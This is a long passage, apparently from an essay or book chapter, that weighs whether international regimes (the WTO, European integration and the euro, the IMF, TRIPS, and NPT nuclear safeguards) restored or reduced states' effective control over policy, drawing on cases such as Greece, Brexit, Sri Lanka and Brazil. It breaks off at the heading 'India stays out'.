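The Australian salmon case shows how far the new rules reached. Australia restricted imports of uncooked Canadian salmon to keep out fish diseases. WTO law let it decide how much risk to accept, even none, but required it to treat similar risks alike. Australia lost because its risk assessment was weak and because it had been less strict about imported bait herring and live ornamental fish, which could also carry disease. Australia already controlled its salmon imports before it joined the WTO, so membership left it with less control on this issue. In return, it gained the right to challenge other countries'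 bans on Australian food.

WTO judges did not always narrow the room for domestic policy. In the early 1990s, two GATT panels considered an American embargo on tuna caught in ways that killed many dolphins. According to Howse and Nicolaidis, the panels invented limits that excluded all such measures from the GATT's exceptions. In the later dispute over shrimp and sea turtles, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that a measure of this kind could qualify for an exception.

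The WTO also made rulings harder to block. Under the GATT, the losing government could block a ruling. From 1995, a ruling stood unless every member, including the winner, rejected it. In *WTO Report Card II*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Lash and Griswold (2000) deny that this surrendered sovereignty. The WTO cannot fine a member or change its laws. If a government refuses to comply, the WTO can only approve trade sanctions by the country that complained.

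The European Union (EU) lost cases over its restrictions on bananas and on beef from hormone-treated cattle. The United States imposed annual sanctions of $191 million in the first case and $117 million in the second, but the EU had still not complied in either case when Lash and Griswold wrote. This supports their point for large economies, but a small country could find similar sanctions much harder to bear, and its own threat to retaliate would put much less pressure on a large one.

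### The loss of the Appellate Body

American governments later saw the Appellate Body as a court that added to the treaties. They objected especially to its rulings against American anti-dumping duties, extra tariffs on goods that exporters sell abroad too cheaply. The complaint resembles Jackson's concern about treaty bodies that develop new obligations after members have joined. Since appointments need consensus, any WTO member can block them. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016, the first Trump administration extended the block to all vacancies, and the Biden administration kept it in place. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needs to hear an appeal, and the last one left in 2020.

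In 2026 the WTO still has panels that hear disputes, but no working appeal court. A government that loses can therefore appeal "into the void", which prevents the ruling from becoming binding and in practice restores the veto that losing governments used to have. The United States did this in 2023 after panels had ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs, and Indonesia did the same over its restrictions on nickel exports.

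More than fifty WTO members, including the EU, China, Japan and, since 2025, Britain, have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves. These governments evidently still think binding rulings are worth the constraints they impose. The United States stayed out, and in 2025 it raised many tariffs above the levels it had promised at the WTO. It recovered much of its legal freedom without leaving the organisation, which few other members could have done with so little harm to themselves.

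### The rescue of the European nation state

European integration involves a much larger transfer of powers. In *The European Rescue of the Nation-State* (1992), the historian Alan Milward argued that integration nevertheless saved the states that took part. Depression, defeat and occupation had discredited most of them. They won back their citizens' loyalty after 1945 by promising jobs, welfare and secure farm incomes, and they integrated where they could not keep those promises alone.

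Belgian coal is one of his main examples. Belgium's mines were expensive to work, but closing them quickly would have devastated the mining districts. Under the European Coal and Steel Community, founded in the early 1950s, a levy on cheaper German and Dutch coal helped subsidise Belgian mines during the transition. Belgium could have kept foreign coal out by itself, but it could not have made foreign producers pay for the adjustment.

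Milward explains well why governments integrated, but he does not show that they had to. Sweden stayed out of the Community and its successor until 1995 and built one of Europe's most generous welfare states. But it belonged to the GATT and a smaller European free-trade area, so its history is stronger evidence against the need for deep integration than against the need for any international regime. If Moravcsik is right about executives, integration partly rescued the power of ministers.

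### A vote on monetary policy

By the early 1990s, most members of the Community had removed their capital controls but still linked their currencies to the German mark. They therefore had to follow the interest rates of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, which set rates to suit German conditions. After reunification, the Bundesbank kept rates high to restrain inflation in Germany, so its neighbours had to keep theirs high too. Britain and Italy could not hold their exchange rates and dropped out of the Exchange Rate Mechanism in September 1992.

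The euro gave its members a say in this decision. The governor of each member's central bank sits on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), and since 2015 the governors have taken turns to vote. Governors may not take instructions from their governments, so a state does not fully control its governor's vote.

Bulgaria, which adopted the euro in January 2026, is close to the best case for the new-sovereignty argument. Since 1997 it had operated a currency board, which tied its currency first to the mark and then to the euro and left it almost no monetary policy of its own. By joining, it gave up very little control and gained a seat on the ECB's Governing Council. Denmark keeps its currency fixed to the euro and normally follows the ECB's decisions without having a vote on them. However, it can legally break the link, and its voters chose to keep that freedom in a 2000 referendum.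 Sweden lets its currency float and sets its own interest rates, and a country that would otherwise do the same gives up real control by adopting the euro.

### Greece in 2015

Lenders had lost confidence in Greece by 2010, after it revealed that its budget deficit was far larger than reported. The euro left Greece with neither of the protections in the Bretton Woods bargain. It had no currency of its own to devalue, and its rescue loans came with detailed conditions on spending, pensions and wages. Output fell by about a quarter, and unemployment passed 27 per cent in 2013.

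In January 2015 voters elected a government led by Alexis Tsipras that promised to end these policies. Talks with the creditors failed in June. When the ECB declined to increase emergency lending to Greek banks, the government closed them and limited cash withdrawals to 60 euros a day. On 5 July, 61 per cent of voters rejected the creditors' terms in a referendum. Eight days later Tsipras accepted a new programme with conditions at least as strict, in return for loans of up to 86 billion euros. He won another election in September.

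Defenders of the euro can fairly say that Greece would have faced painful cuts with its own currency too, and that few countries in its position could have borrowed so much on such easy terms. Most Greeks told pollsters that they wanted to keep the euro, but leaving would have meant new banknotes, a collapse in the value of savings and probably a wider default. Like state C in the earlier example, Greece stayed in a regime that had made leaving dangerous, so its decision to stay does not show that membership had given it more control. On the evidence of 2015, the new-sovereignty argument fails for Greece, because its government could not carry out the policy its voters had just endorsed and its seat at the ECB did not help.

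### Britain leaves

Britain's departure from the EU tests the argument on a rich state with its own currency and a real choice about membership. In the 2016 referendum, 52 per cent voted to leave. Lord Ashcroft conducted a large poll that day, in which 49 per cent of Leave voters said their main reason was the principle that decisions about Britain should be taken in Britain. Another third chose control over immigration and borders. In a 2017 policy paper, the government conceded that Parliament had remained sovereign throughout Britain's membership, but added that "it has not always felt like that".

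Britain did regain some control. It now decides which EU citizens may come to work, as it always has for people from elsewhere. Net migration nevertheless rose to more than 900,000 a year in 2023, mainly because British governments issued more visas to people from outside the EU. Tighter British rules then brought it down to about 204,000 in the year to June 2025. Britain can also make its own trade agreements. In 2025 the United States set a basic tariff of 10 per cent on most British goods, compared with 15 per cent on most goods from the EU.

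The economic cost of Brexit appears to be large. In *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared Britain with similar economies and studied how exposed individual firms were to Brexit. They estimate that by 2025 it had reduced British output by 6 to 8 per cent and business investment by 12 to 18 per cent. Nobody can observe a Britain that stayed in the EU, and the pandemic and the energy crisis make the comparison harder. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, has used a smaller figure, a long-run productivity loss of about 4 per cent. Even this is many times the gain the government expected from joining the main Pacific trade pact, less than 0.1 per cent of national income.

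Britain has also lost its vote on rules that still affect it. Northern Ireland follows many EU rules on goods to avoid a customs border on the island of Ireland. In May 2025 the British government agreed in principle to follow EU food-safety rules as they change, with the European Court of Justice as the final authority on EU law. Britain would be consulted about new rules but could not vote on them.

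This evidence does not prove Leave voters wrong, because someone who objects on principle to laws made in Brussels may accept a lower income to avoid them. But many voters have changed their minds. In January 2025 the polling company YouGov found that 55 per cent of Britons thought it had been wrong to leave the EU and 30 per cent thought it had been right.

### The four questions

After 1945, states had already lost control over trade and money before they joined international institutions, because no government could open foreign markets or stop competitive devaluation alone. Bulgaria had likewise lost control over its money before it adopted the euro, but a country willing and able to let its currency float would not have. Britain in 2016 already ran its own monetary policy and controlled immigration from outside the EU, so it had less control to recover through membership than most member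 states.

**Did the regimes restore control, and what did members give up?** The Bretton Woods and GATT rules were a good exchange for members, who gave up modest freedoms and kept the policies their voters cared about most. The evidence that these rules caused the post-war boom is much weaker. Under the WTO, members gained wider market access but lost more legal freedom, some of it through later rulings. During the crisis, Greece lost far more control through the euro than it gained.

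The states in the western economic core helped choose the institutions' purpose and rules, under American leadership. Greece had freely joined the euro, but it had little influence over the terms of its rescue.

Most governments have stayed in these regimes, and many have rebuilt an appeals system for WTO disputes without the United States. Britain's voters chose to leave the EU, but its governments kept the country in the WTO and later joined that appeals system, so they continued to accept binding international rules.

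## IMF lending and patent rules in developing countries

When governments designed the IMF in 1944, most of Africa and much of Asia and the Caribbean were under colonial rule. Those countries later joined economic institutions whose rules the rich states had largely written. They are a harder test for the new-sovereignty argument, which assumes three things about a state that joins a regime:

1. It can form social purposes of its own and pursue them.
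2. It had a say in the rules.
3. It has the officials, lawyers, money and industry it needs to use them.

### Doubts about these assumptions

In *Quasi-States* (1990), the political scientist Robert Jackson (not the Jackson of *Sovereignty-Modern*) argued that many former colonies existed as states mainly because other states recognised them. In earlier centuries, a government that could not control its territory risked losing it to a stronger one. After 1945, the United Nations admitted new states whether or not they could govern effectively. Jackson wrote that these states had "negative sovereignty", the right to be left alone, but lacked "positive sovereignty", the ability to provide services such as security and schools. Such a state may be unable to use the rules of a regime it has joined, so the third assumption can fail. The first can fail too, because rulers protected by recognition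 may pursue purposes their people do not share.

In *The many faces of sovereignty*, Yoon (2024) warns that outsiders have often justified intervention by calling states deficient. This description also leaves out how those states became weak. Colonial governments built institutions to extract resources, and at independence many European owners moved their capital to tax havens, where the new governments could not tax it.

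The legal scholar Antony Anghie doubts the second assumption. In his history, as Yoon recounts it, European lawyers developed the idea of sovereignty partly to manage relations with the peoples Europe was colonising. They held that universal law bound non-Europeans, but they did not recognise them as full sovereigns. Independence brought formal equality, but under the doctrine of state succession a new government still had to repay colonial debts and honour mining concessions granted by the colonial power. If Anghie is right, former colonies were absent from some negotiations, and others had also decided which earlier commitments they inherited.

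Adom Getachew's *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019) is about leaders such as Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana and Michael Manley of Jamaica. They thought that rich countries could still dominate an independent state through trade and finance, and that only new international institutions could prevent this. They therefore accepted much of the reasoning behind the new-sovereignty argument, but objected that the existing institutions served other people's purposes.

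### How an IMF programme works

Each IMF member has a quota, based roughly on the size of its economy. The quota determines how much the member pays in, how much it can normally borrow and most of its votes. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the Fund's unit of account, each worth about $1.37 in May 2026) in its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes and Sri Lanka has about 0.14 per cent. Changing quotas requires 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block a change alone.

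A country that is running out of foreign currency negotiates a programme with the Fund's staff and sets out its commitments in a letter. The Executive Board, which has 25 directors, then votes on the loan. The Fund pays in instalments and reviews progress before each one, usually every three or six months. The conditions come in several forms:

- Prior actions are steps the government must take before the Board approves a loan or completes a review.
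- Quantitative performance criteria are numerical targets, such as a limit on government borrowing. A government that misses one needs a waiver from the Board.
- Structural benchmarks are reforms, such as a new tax law. A government can miss one without needing a waiver, but the staff take it into account.

Sri Lanka stopped paying most of its foreign creditors in 2022. In 2023 the IMF approved a four-year loan of about $3 billion, or 395 per cent of the country's quota. According to the statement in Lanka Business Online's *IMF Board Approves Sri Lanka's Fifth & Sixth Reviews* (2026), the government had met its prior actions by again setting fuel and electricity prices high enough to cover costs. But it had broken promises not to run up new foreign arrears or tighten import restrictions. The IMF's Board still released $695 million. It also accepted a looser budget for 2026, after a cyclone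 and the war in the Middle East, on condition that from 2027 Sri Lanka returned to its target of 2.3 per cent of national income for the budget balance before interest payments.

The Fund can evidently be flexible, but electricity prices, which elected politicians normally set, had become part of a negotiation with a lender. Egypt's programme, agreed in 2022, covers similar policies. The Rio Times' *Egypt Awaits IMF Board Vote on US$2.3B* (2026) reports that Fund staff have pressed for a flexible exchange rate and timely fuel price adjustments, and have welcomed the sale of state-owned assets.

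### What the conditions required, 1985 to 2014

For its first four decades, the IMF mostly told borrowers how far to reduce their deficits and left them to decide which taxes to raise or which spending to cut. This fitted the post-war bargain of embedded liberalism. In the 1980s, partly under American pressure, it began to ask for specific reforms, such as privatisation and the removal of import restrictions. After heavy criticism of its role in the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s, it promised fewer conditions and more "policy space". "We don't do that any more," Christine Lagarde, then its managing director, said of structural adjustment in 2014.

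Kentikelenis, Stubbs and King (2016), in *IMF conditionality and development policy space, 1985–2014*, checked this claim against the Fund's archives. They extracted 55,465 conditions for 131 countries from 4,590 loan documents, counted those that applied to each country in each year, and sorted them by type and policy area. They defined policy space as a government's freedom to choose how to correct a large imbalance. A limit on the deficit leaves some of that freedom, but an order to raise value-added tax does not.

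The median programme had about 42 conditions a year between 1996 and 2007. The number fell to between 33 and 35 just after the 2008 financial crisis and rose to 44 in 2014. The average number of structural conditions peaked at about 16 in 1998–99. It was 12.1 in 2014, the same as in 2001–07 and far above the level before 1994. Mauritania spent 25 of the 30 years under IMF programmes and received 1,058 conditions in all.

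Some of the IMF's apparent restraint after 2008 may only reflect reforms that borrowers had already completed. Countries that borrowed repeatedly had a median of two conditions a year on state-owned companies before 2009 and none afterwards, when they had fewer such companies left to sell or reform. New borrowers had a median of one.

The Fund had also started to set minimum levels, or floors, for spending on health, education and other social programmes. Kentikelenis and colleagues found 472 of these floors in 29 countries in sub-Saharan Africa since 2000. They could trace the outcome for 362, and governments had missed nearly half of those. The countries with the worst records on the floors consistently met their budget targets, often by a wide margin. The researchers suspect that strict budget targets took priority over social spending, which is plausible because the floors were almost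 always non-binding. But the figures would look the same if governments didn't want to spend more on health.

Romania is a clearer case of conflict with domestic institutions. Its programme included a 15 per cent cut in pensions, which the constitutional court struck down in 2010. According to Kentikelenis and colleagues, the reform package returned a few months later as a prior action requiring parliament to pass it, which parliament eventually did over the president's objections.

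The study has limits, most of which it acknowledges. It counts the sale of a national telephone company and a minor change to accounting rules as one condition each. Previous research has found the number of conditions a reasonable proxy for how intrusive a programme is, but the count doesn't measure whether the programme helped. A long list of conditions might severely restrict a finance ministry and still prevent a banking collapse that would have restricted it more.

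### The Fund's reply and later evidence

The IMF (2019) describes its programmes as "shock absorbers". Countries often come to it when their economies are already under serious threat, and its loans meet urgent needs and attract money from other lenders. Borrowers should therefore be compared with countries in crisis that get no loan, and even a strict programme could leave a government with more control than it would have without one.

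The Fund's own evaluators give it some support. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Structural Conditionality in IMF-Supported Programs* (2018) found some progress in reducing the number of structural conditions. In a later study of programmes from 2008 to 2019, the Office scored each programme's conditions and found that they had broadly promoted reform and growth. However, the Bretton Woods Project's *Structural adjustment is dead long live structural adjustment* (2019) points out that the Fund's own 2018 review found that the number of structural conditions had risen.

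In the same review, the IMF's directors agreed that its growth forecasts had often been too optimistic, partly because staff underestimated the harm from budget cuts and overestimated the benefits of structural reforms. The Independent Evaluation Office adds that political pressures in the negotiations encouraged both sides to agree on ambitious forecasts. If a government accepts painful cuts because it expects growth that never comes, its consent is less meaningful.

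The Fund concluded another review of its conditions on 24 September 2026. Eurodad's *Global civil society warns IMF against a return to deeper austerity* (2026) reports that ten days earlier, more than 130 civil society groups had written to the Fund's board to oppose programmes that make most of their spending cuts at the start. Oxfam's *The IMF is "taking another step back towards the dark era"* (2026) complains that the board ignored these warnings, but welcomes the board's recognition that programmes should consider who bears the costs. Oxfam is a campaigning organisation, and it will take some years of new programmes to show whether it is right.

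The Jakarta Post's *The program redesign the IMF needs* (2026) also criticises programmes under which a government cuts investment in health, education and infrastructure while it keeps repaying private creditors who refuse to lend it more. The Fund's rules already require that a country's debt be sustainable or that its government seek a restructuring. If the Fund applies this test too generously, a loan meant to give the government time mainly helps its creditors get their money out.

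### Governments that want conditions

Some governments may ask for the conditions they later appear to resent. Kentikelenis and colleagues concede that their data cannot rule this out. The political scientist James Vreeland gives the example of Uruguay in 1990, whose new president, Luis Alberto Lacalle, signed an IMF agreement although the country had comfortable foreign reserves. Vreeland argues that Lacalle wanted the conditions because they made his reforms harder to reject, since opponents who blocked the reforms would also provoke a dispute with the Fund.

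This resembles Moravcsik's account of European ministers using integration against their domestic opponents, and it raises the same doubt about whether the public gains. Romania's pensioners were not a narrow lobby, and the court and the president were legitimate parts of the state.

The defence does weaken the use of condition counts to measure how much the Fund imposed. If a finance minister suggested ten of a programme's forty conditions, a count of forty is too high. Readers can't tell from a letter of intent who suggested each condition, because the government signs all the commitments as its own.

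### Patents on medicines

The WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) came into force in 1995. Raustiala describes it as largely an American initiative, since the United States was a leading producer of medicines and films. TRIPS sets minimum standards that every member's law must meet, including a 20-year patent term. It also regulates the civil and criminal remedies that national courts must offer. The United States had to lengthen its own patent term by only about three years.

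For many developing countries the change was much larger. When the negotiations began in 1986, about 50 countries did not grant patents on medicines. India's 1970 law protected the process for making a drug but not the drug itself, so Indian companies could legally copy a foreign medicine if they found another way to make it. The law suited a poor country with good chemists. The economist Dani Rodrik, quoted at length in *International Economic Law and Disintegration* (Arcuri, 2020), argues that developing countries need different institutions from rich ones, and patent law is a good example.

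TRIPS gave India until 2005 to introduce patents on medicines themselves. Before that, its older law let Indian companies make much cheaper versions of drugs. In 2000, a year's treatment with the main HIV drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient in rich countries. In February 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered a version to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350 per patient per year. At the time, 39 drug companies were suing the South African government over a 1997 law meant to make medicines cheaper. They dropped the case in April after protests around the world.

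Supporters of TRIPS reply that companies will not develop new drugs if others can copy them at once. This is a serious argument for patents in rich markets, which provide most of the industry's revenue. It is much weaker for very poor countries, whose patients add little to companies' incentive to do research and may go without the drug if the price is high.

Developing countries took part in the negotiations and got something in return, notably a promise to end quotas on their textile exports by 2005. But the WTO agreements came as a single package, and the United States and the European Community planned to leave the old GATT. A government that refused TRIPS would therefore have lost its guaranteed access to the largest markets. A government facing that choice would have joined to avoid exclusion, like state C. Developing countries had also faced pressure before TRIPS. In 1988 the United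 States imposed tariffs on Brazilian goods because Brazil did not patent medicines.

### Exceptions for public health

TRIPS lets governments issue compulsory licences, which allow someone to make a patented product without the owner's consent, provided the owner is paid. It was unclear how freely governments could issue them. In November 2001, after pressure from African countries, Brazil and India, WTO ministers adopted the Doha Declaration on TRIPS and public health. The declaration confirmed that each member may decide the grounds for a licence and what counts as a national emergency.

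Brazil used this freedom in 2007, when it issued a compulsory licence for the HIV drug efavirenz and bought Indian copies at less than a third of the patent owner's price. But Brazil had a large public health system, its own laboratories and enough diplomatic influence to withstand criticism. A country without a drug industry had a further problem. It could not make the medicines itself, and factories elsewhere could not freely export to it because TRIPS required production under a compulsory licence to be mainly for the producing country's own market.

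WTO members agreed on a way around this in 2003. An importing country notifies the WTO of what it needs, and an exporting country issues a special licence for that quantity. Rwanda notified the WTO in 2007, and the Canadian company Apotex shipped HIV drugs there in 2008 and 2009. Nobody else completed the procedure in the following years. Defenders of the procedure say that most countries could buy cheap Indian drugs without using it. Apotex complained that the procedure was too complicated to repeat.

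In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed suspending patents and several other intellectual property rights for all products used against Covid-19. The decision WTO ministers reached in June 2022 covered only vaccines and dealt mainly with patents. It allowed eligible developing countries, for five years, to authorise vaccine production without the patent owner's consent and export as many of the doses as they liked. Vaccines were no longer scarce when the decision was made, and manufacturers also needed technical knowledge that it did not oblige anyone to share. In the first two years, no government notified the WTO that it had used the decision. Ministers had planned to decide within six months whether to include tests and treatments, but members never agreed.

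### Special terms and legal victories

The WTO also gives developing countries what it calls special and differential treatment. They often get more time to apply new rules, and rich countries may offer them lower tariffs without asking for the same in return. The least developed members do not have to protect patents on medicines until 2033. These provisions mostly restore some of the legal freedom that the main rules take away. They do less to increase these countries' control, because rich countries grant the tariff preferences voluntarily and can withdraw them.

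The WTO also lets a small state take a large one to court. In 2003 Antigua and Barbuda, which has fewer than 100,000 people, complained that the United States kept out its online gambling companies. It won in 2005. American negotiators had apparently opened this market by accident when they made promises about recreational services. The judges accepted that restrictions on gambling could protect public morals, but they objected to rules that seemed to let American companies, but not foreign ones, take remote bets on horse races.

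Although Antigua won a favourable ruling, the United States did not open the market. Retaliatory tariffs would have hurt Antigua's own consumers much more than American exporters, so WTO arbitrators let it suspend American intellectual property rights worth $21 million a year instead. It had asked for $3.4 billion. Antigua received final permission in 2013 but was reluctant to use it, and did not do so in the decade that followed.

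Brazil did better when it challenged American subsidies to cotton growers in 2002, which encouraged overproduction and lowered world prices. It won, and in 2009 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate. Brazil published a list of American goods to target and prepared to suspend patents and copyrights. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton farmers, and in 2014 it paid a final $300 million to end the dispute. It also changed its export credits and some subsidies, but continued to support its own growers.

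Benin and Chad, which depend heavily on cotton, had joined Brazil's case as third parties but won no settlement of their own. No government in sub-Saharan Africa brought a complaint in the WTO's first 25 years. An advisory centre in Geneva has offered poor countries cheap legal help since 2001, but it cannot give them Brazil's ability to retaliate.

### The New International Economic Order

In the 1970s, developing countries tried to change the rules. Their programme, the New International Economic Order, came out of the Non-Aligned Movement, the Group of 77 developing countries and the UN's trade and development conference. They used the UN General Assembly, the one international body in which they had a majority. Every state has one vote there, so governments with little money could use their legal equality to demand the means to govern effectively.

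In 1962 the Assembly had already declared that states have permanent sovereignty over their natural resources. In 1974 it adopted a declaration on the new order and then, by 120 votes to 6, a charter of states' economic rights and duties. The charter affirmed the right to regulate foreign companies and to nationalise their property in return for "appropriate compensation". Western governments had long insisted on a stricter standard of compensation.

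Yoon stresses that the programme went well beyond a right to be left alone. Many developing countries exported raw materials, whose prices had tended to fall relative to those of manufactured goods. They proposed export quotas and an international fund that would buy up stocks to support prices. Each exporter would have given up some freedom over how much to sell, in the hope of getting higher prices. They also wanted an international code of conduct for multinational companies, and in 1975 the Assembly endorsed automatic transfers from rich countries to poor ones.

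This is the new-sovereignty argument with different beneficiaries, since rich states would have accepted limits on their legal freedom so that poor states could gain effective control. The programme failed largely because the rich states refused and the Assembly's resolutions could not bind them. Developing countries also disagreed about whether to stabilise commodity prices or raise them, and the oil and debt crises divided and weakened them further. It is uncertain whether the programme would have helped ordinary people, because the money would have gone to governments. Arcuri's warning about Rodrik's position, that a nation state with more power will not necessarily use it for equality or democracy, applies here too.

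South Africa's later experience shows how little legal freedom can achieve alone. A 2002 mining law required companies to bring more black South Africans into ownership and management. European investors challenged it before an international tribunal in *Foresti* and obtained a settlement that spared them from selling a 26 per cent share. South Africa then ended several of its investment treaties and passed a law in 2015 that sent such disputes to its own courts first. This restored its right to decide, but, as Yoon points out, much of the wealth accumulated under colonial rule and apartheid had already left the country, and no South African law could redistribute it.

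### Applying the four questions

IMF lending and TRIPS differ clearly on the first question. Sri Lanka had lost control of its foreign payments before its IMF programme began, and most borrowers approach the Fund in some similar trouble. India in 1994 had chosen its own patent law, and its industry made cheap medicines under that law. India had not lost control over medicines, so TRIPS had none to restore.

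IMF loans can therefore restore some control, but borrowers give up some sovereignty in return, and they give up more when the Fund chooses the means as well as the target. The social spending floors and the overoptimistic forecasts suggest that many borrowers got less from the loans than they expected. TRIPS reduced countries' control over medicines, and the Doha Declaration restored part of it to countries able to use it. Access to textile markets was real compensation for some members, but they gave up some control over medicines to get it.

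Borrowers help write their own IMF programmes but have little influence over the Fund's general rules. Developing countries took part in the TRIPS negotiations but had no good alternative to signing. The Doha Declaration is the best evidence for the new-sovereignty argument, because a coalition of poorer states secured the interpretation of TRIPS it wanted on a matter their societies plainly cared about.

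Almost no government has left the IMF or the WTO, but some have worked hard to avoid needing IMF loans. After the crisis of the late 1990s, several Asian governments built up large reserves of foreign currency. In 2005 and 2006, Brazil and Argentina repaid their IMF loans ahead of schedule, and demand for lending fell so far that the IMF laid off staff. Demand returned with the global financial crisis, and the IMF made 129 new loans to 76 countries between 2009 and 2014.

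## Nuclear safeguards and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Trade rules and IMF loans greatly affect a country's economic policy, but not its defences. Under the nuclear regime, most members must renounce the most destructive type of weapon and let foreign inspectors check that they have done so. The first proposal for such a regime would have gone much further.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the US representative on the UN's Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. Governments could still do safer work under licence, such as medical research with radioactive isotopes.

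The idea came from a report that Robert Oppenheimer and other advisers had written for the State Department that spring. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors at a national plant would have to judge what its owners intended. If the authority alone were allowed to run such plants, inspectors could establish a violation just by finding a national one.

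Baruch added that violators should face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up those it had, but only once the controls were working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, banning nuclear weapons first, destroying existing ones within three months and settling the controls later. The Soviet government had both sovereignty and security reasons to refuse Baruch's version. An authority in which the United States could usually count on a majority would have owned part of Soviet industry, and its staff would have travelled around a country that kept most foreigners out. Without a veto, the Soviet Union could not have blocked its own punishment. The United States would also have kept its bombs during the transition and would still have known how to build them afterwards.

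The commission approved the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945, so he might well have refused a fairer offer too. But the terms gave him a good reason to refuse, because they required states to give up a great deal of sovereignty and required the weaker side to do so first.

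### The bargain of 1968

By 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, left nuclear plants in national hands. The governments wanted to prevent the spread of these weapons because they believed it "would seriously enhance the danger of nuclear war" (preamble, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, UN Office for Disarmament Affairs).

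The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. That covers the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Five articles contain most of the bargain:

- Article II commits non-nuclear states not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them.
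- Article III requires them to accept safeguards, meaning checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear activities.
- Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge.
- Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline.
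- Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. The member judges this for itself but has to give its reasons to the Security Council.

Article IV does not mention enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent and bombs typically need about 90 per cent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. A country can therefore come close to being able to build a bomb without clearly breaking the treaty, and then withdraw from it.

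### What inspectors may do

The IAEA, founded in 1957 and now a common model in proposals for governing AI, carries out nuclear safeguards under an agreement with each country. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the government keeps accounts of all its nuclear material and reports changes to the agency. Inspectors check these reports by counting and weighing items, taking samples, and leaving seals and cameras in place between visits. They aim to detect quickly whether enough material for a bomb has gone missing. The IAEA sets that amount at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

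The government also has to supply the designs of its nuclear facilities. Under the original rule, it could normally wait until 180 days before a new facility received nuclear material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran, explains that the later rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the designs as soon as the government decides to build.

Inspectors mostly visit agreed points at sites the government has declared. The IAEA can ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it has rarely done so. Iraq took advantage of these limits. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a secret enrichment programme, part of it at a site they had been visiting regularly.

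In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which its Board of Governors approved in 1997. A state that accepts it also reports on its uranium mines, on fuel research that uses no nuclear material and on the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if the building is on a site they are already inspecting, and they can test dust for traces of uranium or plutonium. These powers help the agency judge whether a state has material it never declared, whereas the ordinary agreement works best for showing that declared material is still there. The Protocol is voluntary, and more than 140 states have brought it into force.

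Members keep some protection because they can reject a particular inspector and, under the Protocol, shield commercial secrets from view. Inspectors cannot seize material or close a plant themselves. If the 35-country Board finds that a state has broken its agreement, it reports the matter to the Security Council.

### What a country gains by giving up the bomb

Suppose two neighbouring states would both rather live without nuclear weapons, but each would build them if it suspected the other. Their problem is easier than that of states A and B in the earlier example, because neither wants to cheat. They mainly need reliable information, and safeguards provide it. Each government gives up a weapon it would rather not have and gains some control over a danger outside its jurisdiction. If one state secretly wants the bomb, safeguards give the other a better chance of being warned.

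This assurance covers only neighbours that have joined and material that inspectors can find. It does nothing about the arsenals of the five nuclear-weapon states. Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on its territory and joined the NPT in 1994, after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. (Ukraine never had full operational control of the weapons, so it is uncertain whether keeping them would have protected it.)

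States in the treaty also gain access to technology. The IAEA helps its members use radiation in medicine and farming, and suppliers sell reactors more readily to countries under full safeguards. But suppliers have restricted sales of enrichment technology since the 1970s, even to treaty members with a good record, so members have received less than the wording of Article IV suggests.

The unequal status of the five nuclear-weapon states is a serious problem for the new-sovereignty argument. The IMF gives powerful states more votes on rules that formally apply to everyone, whereas the NPT gives the five different obligations. They may keep their weapons while they negotiate, and they accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. A non-nuclear state might still be better off than with no treaty. But disarmament was part of what it was promised in return for accepting Article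 II, so every decade without progress makes its bargain worse.

### Brazil and Argentina inspect each other

In the 1970s and 1980s, Brazil and Argentina were wary neighbours that both developed uranium enrichment in secret and stayed out of the NPT, which they considered discriminatory. After military rule ended, their presidents visited each other's nuclear plants. In 1991 the two governments created a joint inspectorate, ABACC, through which each country's inspectors check the other's facilities. They also signed a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA, whose inspectors work alongside ABACC's but draw their own conclusions.

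Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. By then each had good information about the other, so much of the gain in control came from a two-member regime they had designed themselves. This case is one of the clearest successes for the new-sovereignty argument, but it offers less support for the NPT in particular.

Brazil has nevertheless refused the Additional Protocol. In its 2008 defence strategy, it ruled out accepting further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. It also wants to protect its technology. In 2004 it would not let inspectors see the centrifuges at its Resende plant, and the IAEA settled for checking the pipes and valves around them. Brazil is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine, which the navy does not want outsiders to examine closely. The government evidently thinks that it already provides enough assurance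 and that more openness would have drawbacks and no benefits.

### India stays out

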